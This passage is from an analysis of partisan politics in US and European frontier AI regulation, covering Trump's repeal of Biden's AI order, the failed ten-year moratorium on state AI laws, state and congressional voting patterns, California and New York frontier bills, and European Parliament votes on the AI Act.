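Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January through Order 14148, according to the notes to the US Code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Accounts of the repeal often credit Order 14179 of 23 January instead, as Trump himself later did. Order 14148 was a long list of Biden's measures to cancel, and the AI order was the 59th item. The repeal was therefore partly a general clearing-out of Biden's policies, and it may not reflect a considered view of frontier AI.

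Biden's officials had tried to make the reporting duty more secure by writing it into a regulation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, but the rule had not been finalized when Biden left office, and it relied on the order that Trump revoked.

The testing agreements continued under Trump. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* reported that government scientists, working with Britain's AISI, had found security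 problems in both companies' systems. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with the past, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Yet the tasks he gave CAISI included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also wanted it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which suited the administration's free-market side.

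Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the US AI Safety Institute's core mission continued under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed. The testing did continue, but the priorities changed as Carvao described. Party is a doubtful explanation even for that change, because a Labour minister had renamed the British institute less than four months earlier and had also directed it to focus on weapons and cyberattacks.

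Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule days before he left office. It limited exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. In May 2025 Trump's officials announced that they would replace the rule and told staff not to enforce it. A year later they still had not formally rescinded it, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had decided that the blanket instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials drafted a replacement but withdrew it, and a former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views inside the administration.

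### Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump's Executive Order 14179, sets a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. Trump also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a complaint more about culture than about the cost of regulation. The order does not mention dangerous capabilities. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

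The action plan followed on 23 July. Its full text is available as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Some of its policies would appeal to free-market conservatives, since it sets out to cut red tape on the grounds that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Others would appeal to cultural conservatives. The plan calls for removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, and promises that federal agencies will buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

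The rest is about security, and much of it could have come from Biden's staff. Trump's advisers accepted that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposed a research programme on explaining and controlling them. They warned that the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They argued for testing American models first because the US leads in AI, so the dangers found in its models show what its adversaries will soon have. CAISI would therefore evaluate frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", recruit leading researchers and keep its tests up to date.

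Trump's advisers went further on biology. AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but that person would still need genetic material, which laboratories can order from specialist suppliers. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Biden's order had also tied research money to screening. Trump's advisers were therefore willing to impose rules to reduce an AI-related danger, but they applied them to the laboratories that buy DNA, not to the companies that build the models.

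Specialists outside government liked the plan's passages on testing. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, listed the evaluation of frontier models among its most promising recommendations, though he thought the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The free-market R Street Institute, in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, also approved of keeping the government at the forefront of evaluating these models. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, was more critical, calling the plan "technonationalism" and finding little in it about ethical risks beyond national security.

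### What the security hypothesis explains

If a shared sense of threat leads left and right to adopt similar rules, Trump should have kept controls similar to Biden's. He did keep the focus on some of the same dangers. Biden's reporting duty had covered biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and CAISI continued to test for both, while work on bias fell away. Support from a free-market think tank suggests that economic conservatives did not object to this testing.

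Biden required any developer above the computation threshold to report its test results. Trump dropped that requirement and let companies refuse to take part. The security hypothesis accounts well for what the government wanted to know in 2025, but the partisan hypothesis better explains whether it could require companies to disclose it.

Chip exports are harder to reconcile with the security hypothesis. In the action plan, Trump's advisers called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. Less than five months later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, also to strengthen national security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials had previously refused such sales by default, but from January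 2026 they judged each application separately. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the exports could not reduce supplies to American customers. The US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, argued that controlled sales would strengthen America's technology industry. Biden had also cited security when he restricted chip exports, so knowing that a president cares about security does not tell us which policy he will choose.

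The events of 2025 are only limited evidence against the hypothesis, because the threat was still fairly low: Trump's advisers expected the worst dangers to come in the near future.

### The ten-year moratorium

With the federal duty gone, any new legal duties on American developers were likely to come from the states. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz raised the idea at a hearing, and House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's package of tax and spending cuts.

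Their choice of bill was important because the Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. But everything in a budget bill is supposed to concern the budget, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for broadband. A state that wanted a share of the funds would have to refrain from regulating AI. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the money at stake in his first version at $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that a later version threatened the whole $42 billion programme.

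Few people noticed the ban at first. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, then said she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat it.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if all 47 Democrats and their allies voted to remove the ban, they would need four Republicans for a majority. Marsha Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter against the ban by June, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, and Ron Johnson also opposed it. Opponents outside Congress included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to Cantwell's statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation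 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The White House, Republican leaders in both chambers and large technology companies supported the ban. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

Cruz tried to win over Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, whose musicians worry about AI imitations of their voices. They agreed on a five-year pause, with exemptions for some laws protecting children and performers. But critics argued in WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* that a law would have lost its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cantwell called the deal "just another giveaway" to technology companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and the host of a popular right-wing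 show, was among those who complained to Blackburn's office, Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

### Why 99 votes did not mean agreement

Some of the 99 senators who voted to delete the ban had wanted it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Cruz voted to delete his own proposal after admitting that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once the ban's supporters knew they would lose, voting for it would only have put them on record against laws that protect children. A secret ballot the week before would surely have been much closer.

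The sincere opponents did not want the same thing either.

| Senator | Main objection to the ban | Preferred next step |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican | It would let large technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives | National laws on child safety and privacy, which could then override state ones |
| Ron Johnson, Republican | The federal government should not overrule the states | No federal standard for now |
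| Josh Hawley, Republican | It would stop states from protecting people's data and creative work | More rights for individuals |
| Maria Cantwell, Democrat | It would override state consumer protection | A federal framework that protects consumers and keeps the US ahead |

Blackburn would therefore have accepted preemption on the right terms, while Johnson told reporters to "let the states experiment", as quoted in Spiegelstuff's *GOP squares off over AI ban* (2025). A vote on any federal standard would have split them, but to delete the ban, senators had to agree only that Congress should not impose it.

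The debate also had little to do with frontier AI in the sense used here. Senators talked about deepfakes, robocalls, country singers and children's safety. Hardly any of their arguments indicate whether they would make a company test whether its model could help build a weapon. The vote is good evidence that many Republicans distrusted the technology industry, but weak evidence of how strictly they would regulate frontier AI.

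### Two wings of the right

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke for the free-market technology wing. He called the moratorium the "correct small government position" and wanted a single, moderate federal regime, which he thought would help the US win the AI race (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2025, *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*). His side argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that AI is a matter for Congress because it crosses state borders. Some also feared that Democratic states such as California would in effect write the rules for everyone and give China an advantage.

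The populist wing distrusted the companies. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, told Bannon's audience that the ban was an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", as reported in AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Many populists believed that social media companies had suppressed conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections, and saw no reason to trust the same industry with more powerful technology. "I thought we were the party of individual rights," Hawley told NOTUS, and asked whether people did not have a right to protect their data, art and songs. Bannon said nobody should let "these tech bros" go without regulation for a decade. Others had religious objections. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things anyone could attempt.

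The quarrel had begun before AI became prominent. In the R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, Thierer traced it partly to anger at the technology executives who had removed Trump from their platforms, and partly to a growing group of conservatives who doubt the benefits of innovation in general.

Bannon's demand for regulation would count as left-wing on an economic left–right scale, but his reasons were about culture, authority and nation, which belong to the second dimension. Dividing conservatives into two wings is also a simplification, since Paul and Johnson are free-market conservatives who sided with the populists because they did not want Washington to overrule the states. The two sides agreed about more than their language suggested. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the ban, thought everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China but had "different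 prescriptions for doing so".

### The December order against state laws

Late in 2025 Trump again pressed Congress to preempt state AI laws. He demanded "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted in The Washington Stand, and his allies tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas, objected. So did Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules*, and the defence bill went ahead without preemption.

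Trump then issued an executive order in December. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he looked for other people who might be able to weaken one. The text in the Federal Register (2025) contains these main steps:

- The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate trade between states.
- The Commerce Department lists the most "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some of the remaining broadband money.
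- Other agencies consider withholding grants from states that enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Trump's advisers draft a bill for Congress to preempt state laws.

The second step again tied broadband money to state AI laws, a link the Senate had rejected five months earlier. But Trump had learned from that vote, so the draft bill was to exempt states' own purchases of AI and their laws on child safety, the issue that had done most to defeat the moratorium.

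Trump criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false answers. By then California had passed a disclosure law for frontier developers, and New York adopted one later that month. A federal disclosure standard could in theory have returned the US to level 2, where Biden had left it. But Trump only asked the commission to consider one, and it would have been meant to displace state rules, so the order did not change the US score.

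### A party, or its leader and his donors

All this could reflect Trump and his campaign donors rather than Republican ideology. The technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Trump and his party over 2024 and 2025, according to Public Citizen figures cited in Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. Sacks came from the same investing world as many of the donors. Most Republican governors opposed the moratorium, which would be odd if the moratorium expressed the party's ideology. The pattern continued in 2026, when more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to test and approve powerful models before release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published their letter). That same month, technology billionaires persuaded him to back off an AI order (Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI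 executive order*).

This objection has some support, because Republicans had no settled position on frontier AI before 2025. Hawley proposed licences for advanced models in September 2023. In April 2024 two other Republican senators, Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, joined a Democrat and an independent in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A different Republican president could have drawn on those ideas.

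*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) helps explain why the openness did not last. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and a study of how several early state AI laws passed. Cooperation was common at first because AI was not yet associated with either party. It became harder as AI got tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed, lobbyists organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. Biden's order made regulation stronger by adding a legal duty, and tied AI to an existing partisan dispute by including provisions on discrimination.

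The timing counts against donors as the main cause of the repeal, since Trump promised it in December 2023, about seven months before Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen endorsed him. The timing does not help separate Trump's influence from his party's, because he dominated the party that adopted the same promise in its platform. The governors' behaviour does help, because their letter against the moratorium praised his "vision of American AI dominance" and objected only to losing their own powers. Republican governors, activists and think tanks fought hard for state AI laws but mounted no comparable campaign to save Biden's reporting duty.

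Party probably had a lot to do with the repeal of Biden's order. Trump, his donors and most Republicans wanted fewer federal rules on business, and almost any Republican president would have had reason to revoke a Democrat's order. The campaign against state laws depended more on Trump and the technology wing than on the party as a whole. DeSantis, who ran against Trump for the 2024 nomination, might well have revoked Biden's order too as president, but he opposed preemption when Trump demanded it.

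## How legislators have voted on AI

Only two changes of governing party since 2023 can be used to test whether party affects frontier AI rules, but legislators in American states, Congress and the European Parliament have cast thousands of votes on AI bills over a slightly longer period. Members who vote on the same bill on the same day face the same technology and news, so neither technical progress nor the public mood can explain why one party votes yes more often than another. In American states, Democrats have been more willing than Republicans to protect consumers from AI. There is less evidence on rules for frontier developers, and both parties are divided on them.

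Votes can also be a misleading guide to legislators' views. Party leaders and committee chairs decide which bills reach the floor, and they seldom pick ones they expect to lose. British ministers never introduced the frontier AI bill that Labour promised, so MPs have not voted on it. Legislators also vote tactically once they know the result, as some Republicans did when the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. And each member has only one final vote on a bill that may contain dozens of provisions, including some the member dislikes.

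### State votes before ChatGPT

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied AI bills in all 50 states. Their data cover 181 bills from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law. They found 32 final votes on these bills, in which legislators made more than 1,700 individual choices.

Two coders sorted the bills by purpose. They counted a bill as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. One example is a Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition. Most of the others promoted economic development, such as a Utah bill that set up a partnership between universities and companies to work on AI.

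In simplified form, their model of a legislator's vote is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·Republican + c·Conservatism + controls + state effect + bill effect

p is the probability of a yes vote, Republican is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats, and Conservatism is a score from about −3 to 3. Including both party and ideology separates the effect of being a Republican from that of being conservative. The controls include state unemployment and whether the legislator sat on a committee responsible for the bill. The last two terms allow for states and bills where members of both parties tend to vote yes.

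On consumer-protection bills, the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8 per cent for a Democrat and 84 per cent for a Republican. It also fell by about 20 percentage points from the most liberal ideology score to the most conservative. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a consistent effect.

These results support the partisan hypothesis, though most Republicans still voted yes. The true disagreement was probably larger than 16 points, because bills that badly divide a legislature often never get a final vote. Members of a party also tend to vote together on each of the 32 roll calls, so the 1,700 votes provide less information than 1,700 independent votes would. Parinandi and colleagues accounted for this by treating votes on the same bill as related, and the party difference on consumer protection remained.

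Party mattered less to whether a state passed any AI law. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to pass one, but the evidence was weak, and the average ideology of a state's legislators made no clear difference. States were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suspected that lawmakers did not want voters to think they cared more about AI than about jobs.

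The data stop three months before ChatGPT's release, and the bills mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring or insurance. Republican legislators might have less reason to oppose frontier rules, because those rules cost local businesses little.

### How AI became a party issue

Party conflict over AI grew during those years. Parinandi and colleagues compared the gap between Democratic and Republican votes on AI bills with the gap on other bills. AI was less divisive than other subjects at first, but by 2022 the average AI vote was more divisive than the average vote overall, and the researchers did not claim to know why.

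Jacobson and colleagues proposed that four things can trigger party conflict over a new issue: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to. They traced these triggers through committee hearings, floor debates and votes in three states.

| State and year | What the law did | Vote | What helped or hindered agreement |
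|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the software used to judge whether defendants should be released before trial | Unanimous | Supporters dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and stressed transparency |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers get applicants' consent before using AI to assess video interviews | Support from both parties | The duty was mild |
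| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who relied only on AI to choose interviewees report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans against | Opponents saw reporting as a burden on small businesses |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results | Along party lines | Insurers opposed civil-rights and consumer groups |
| Colorado, 2022 | Restricted facial recognition by police and schools | Some Republican support | Six academics backed the bill, and users of the technology were divided |

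Sponsors could sometimes avoid a fight by moving an issue out of a polarised policy area, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". In Idaho, the bill's Republican sponsor presented it as a safeguard against secretive technology instead of a measure on race and criminal justice. The bail insurance industry also helped him, because it would lose business if courts used the software to release more people without bail. Republicans' sympathy for business can therefore lead them to regulate AI when it threatens an established industry. Senator Marsha Blackburn's defence of Tennessee's musicians during the moratorium fight is a similar example.

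Jacobson and colleagues sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators. About 2 per cent replied, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, but none from California or Texas. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 per cent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans.

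The survey question closest to a frontier AI rule was whether companies should have to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. Forty-five per cent of legislators said they would support such a law, again with no significant difference between the parties. But the survey had so few respondents that only a gap of about 18 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant, so the parties could still differ substantially.

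Some of the widest gaps were on the second dimension. On police use of AI, 51 per cent of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons the figures were 65 and 29 per cent, but the parties hardly differed on driverless cars.

The parties' early agreement may have been shallower than it looked. Jacobson and colleagues suggested that some Republicans accepted mild rules because these implicitly endorsed the use of AI or might prevent stricter ones, while some Democrats saw the same rules as a first step towards more. If so, agreement on disclosure (level 2 of the stringency scale) is weak evidence that the parties would agree on compulsory testing (level 3). Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so their sample excludes any bills that party conflict blocked.

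### Which states introduce AI bills

More recent data suggest that party still matters, but so do money and demography. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, analysed 385 bills from the 2025 state legislative sessions, tracked by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. It can show, for example, that a Democratic governor goes with many AI bills only in a rich state, whereas a regression might estimate how much a Democratic governor adds on average.

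One study scored each US state on five conditions: the age of its population, income per person, poverty, the governor's party and which party its voters favour. A fairly young population combined with Democratic-leaning voters was associated with a large number of AI bills, as was high income combined with a Democratic governor. California, New York and four other states had both combinations. Nevada and Virginia had only the first, and Massachusetts and Connecticut only the second.

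States with Republican-leaning electorates introduced few AI bills, regardless of other factors. Democratic-leaning states introduced many only if their populations were young. States with older, poorer populations also introduced few, even Democratic ones such as Hawaii. Denford and colleagues concluded that a state needs both the will and the capacity to legislate.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, which leaves fewer than two states per combination on average, so a single unusual state can strongly affect it. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one, and a single enthusiastic legislator can introduce several.

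Most of these bills do not concern frontier models either. They deal with matters such as deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions about individuals.

### Frontier bills in the states

The first major American vote on regulating frontier developers was on California's SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train or $10 million to modify (Andrews, *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*). It would have required companies to test their models and publish their safety protocols, to reduce the risk of someone using a model to attack the power grid or help build chemical weapons (ABC News, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*). Developers would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage (Fortune, 2024).

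All four of the bill's sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. The state Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Fortune reported that the Assembly approved it in August by 41 votes to 9, where 41 yes votes were the minimum for a majority of the 80 members. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 yes votes in the final record, probably because members may add their votes after the count if the result stays the same. At least two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted yes.

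The more important split was among Democrats. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives urged Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that regulating models by size and cost could miss dangerous small models while burdening large ones used for harmless tasks. British Conservatives had made a similar argument in 2023. Newsom also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

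A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same lead sponsor, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed a fairly strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| Bill | Main duties on frontier developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Test models, publish safety protocols, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Vetoed by a Democratic governor |
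| SB 53, California, 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | Signed by the same governor |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, and not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Governor sought changes |
| RAISE Act, New York, as agreed in December 2025 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Signed by a Democratic governor |

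Applied to states, the stringency scale would put SB 1047 at level 3 or higher. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases, which the state's attorney general could have enforced in court, came close to level 4. The laws the governors accepted are at level 2. Democratic governors have thus twice settled for disclosure after Democratic legislators voted for strict rules. Governors answer for a whole state's economy and deal directly with companies that might invest elsewhere, which could make them more cautious than legislators from the same party. The same caution may have contributed to Labour's retreat in office.

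Some Republicans have voted for these bills. The New York Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1. Democrats held 41 seats, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. If opposition to frontier rules were central to Republican ideology, we would expect more than one vote against. However, some Republicans may have expected the governor to weaken the bill, and a minority party gains little by opposing a popular bill that will pass anyway.

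Some Republicans have also proposed frontier bills. In Michigan in 2025, Sarah Lightner introduced a bill that would make large developers write safety protocols and undergo outside audits, which would be level 3. In Utah in 2026, Doug Fiefia proposed that frontier developers publish plans for public safety and child protection, and the Trump administration opposed his bill. Such pressure can stop a bill before a final vote, so roll calls may understate Republican interest in frontier rules.

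### Sorting the members of Congress

Congress has held few votes that show where individual members stand on frontier AI, so in 2026 Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, assessed their views from their public statements and the AI bills they had proposed. She classed members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She found enough material on about 256 of the 535 senators and representatives, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans. She then emailed every member to check her classifications, received 38 written statements, interviewed ten members and changed some of the classifications.

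Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of the members in each party took the other party's usual position. Republicans often argued that the US must keep pace with China. Tom McClintock, a California Republican, said, "The less government is involved in this, the better."

The Democrats look less united than the Republicans partly because Mathur changed some classifications after checking them with legislators' staff. She had first put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but moved them to the mixed group when their staff objected that the label was too simple. Without those changes, about 68 per cent of Democrats would have counted as critical, close to the share of Republicans who counted as positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

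Judging by those objections, many Democrats wanted AI rules but did not want to be seen as opposing AI. The Brookings scholar Darrell West pointed to the large sums that AI companies were spending on the 2026 elections. Some Democrats also worried about falling behind China.

The count has two serious limits as a measure of support for regulation. It covers only members who had said or proposed something about AI, and they may have stronger views than those who stayed silent. It also records whether members are positive about AI, which is different from whether they oppose frontier rules. Mathur would probably class a senator who wanted faster permits for data centres as positive, even if that senator also wanted compulsory safety tests. A member's statements can also conflict with their party's usual position, as do those of the Republican Josh Hawley, one of the strongest critics of AI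 companies.

NOTUS also found members who remembered more cooperation. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force, which made 85 recommendations that all 24 members supported. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that much of this cooperation had since "ground to a halt", and blamed Trump's hands-off approach for setting Congress back. The task force members had agreed on recommendations, which are politically easier to support than a binding law.

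### Three votes in the European Parliament

The European Parliament has a wider range of parties and has held several major votes on AI. In June 2023 members adopted a negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. A coalition of the Socialists, the Greens, Renew and the EPP supported the position, according to Volpicelli (2023). The Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024 and the omnibus, which delayed some of the Act's rules, in June 2026.

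The table gives the 2024 and 2026 votes by group, from the roll calls in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Each cell shows votes for, votes against and abstentions, then the share of voters in favour.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4–21–4 (14%) | 8–31–2 (20%) |
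| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 (99%) | 114–4–11 (88%) |
| Greens | 58–6–0 (91%) | 35–2–9 (76%) |
| Renew | 80–2–7 (90%) | 57–0–11 (84%) |
| EPP | 153–1–4 (97%) | 167–0–1 (99%) |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38–8–13 (64%) | 13–0–62 (17%) |
| Identity and Democracy (until 2024) | 41–1–11 (77%) | – |
| Patriots for Europe (from 2024) | – | 20–6–51 (26%) |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (from 2024) | – | 0–0–22 (0%) |
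| No group | 20–7–9 (56%) | 9–14–5 (32%) |
| Total | 523–46–49 (85%) | 423–57–174 (65%) |

The table lists the groups roughly from left to right, although that order does not hold on every issue. The older groups are in the order used by *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025). We can use the table to compare three explanations: economic ideology, the second dimension and attitude to the EU.

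In the final votes, the same four groups, from the Socialists to the EPP, gave both the AI Act and the omnibus most of their votes, and The Left opposed both. If economic ideology had driven these votes, support for the AI Act would have fallen from left to right, because the Act put new duties on business, and support for the omnibus would have risen, because it eased some of those duties.

Attitude to the EU fits this pattern better. The four groups that broadly favour European integration cast 95 per cent of their votes for the Act and 91 per cent for the omnibus. Among the other groups, excluding members who belong to no group, the figures were 59 and 19 per cent. But this explanation does not account well for the 2024 vote, when more than three-quarters of the Identity and Democracy members who voted supported the Act, although their group was one of the most hostile to the EU.

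Hostility to the EU explains an earlier vote on the omnibus even less well. In March 2026 members adopted the Parliament's own version by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The four pro-EU groups together had about 450 members, so even if all of them voted yes, more than 100 votes must have come from other groups. Many members of those other groups abstained in June on the version negotiated with national governments, but the groups had not become more hostile to the EU in the three months between the votes.

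The right-wing groups gave mostly economic reasons for their positions. The ECR abstained because it thought the omnibus did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, and the two groups to its right also wanted more simplification. The Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act at all, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

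These reasons do not fully explain the abstentions. Suppose we rate the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 10, with the original Act at 8 and the omnibus at 6. A member who wants a 2 should vote for the omnibus, because it is closer to that than the original Act is. Abstaining makes more sense as a protest. The omnibus was sure to pass, so right-wing members could show that they wanted more deregulation without losing the deregulation it offered.

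Amendments show what groups want more clearly than final votes do, because members propose them before accepting a compromise. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*, saw "a clear right-left divide" in the amendments to the omnibus that February. Centrist and conservative members wanted to exempt industrial uses of AI and add measures to help business. Progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement and tried to undo most of the Commission's proposed changes. This divide would be expected from the groups' economic ideologies, but the final vote mostly hid it. Leaders' control of the agenda also hid it, since the ECR's amendments in June never came to a vote.

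The second dimension mattered most in 2023, when the dispute was about policing. The EPP opposed a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, which put it at odds with Renew, the Socialists, the Greens and The Left, according to Agence Europe. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reported that the EPP's attempt to allow more police use failed. A large majority of the group still supported the overall text, so the final tally does not show this dispute, the most heated of the week.

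Economic ideology best explains the 2026 amendments, and the second dimension best explains the fight over facial recognition. In the final votes, the groups that had negotiated a compromise generally supported it, while the others were freer to protest. Because pro-EU groups usually do the negotiating, a group's attitude to the EU can seem to affect its vote more than it does.

None of these votes was only on the duties of frontier developers. In 2024 members voted on the whole AI Act, which covers everything from police cameras to hiring software. The omnibus left the main frontier duties in place and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images. Even the Greens and The Left welcomed the ban, so a Green who voted yes may have wanted it while disliking the rest.

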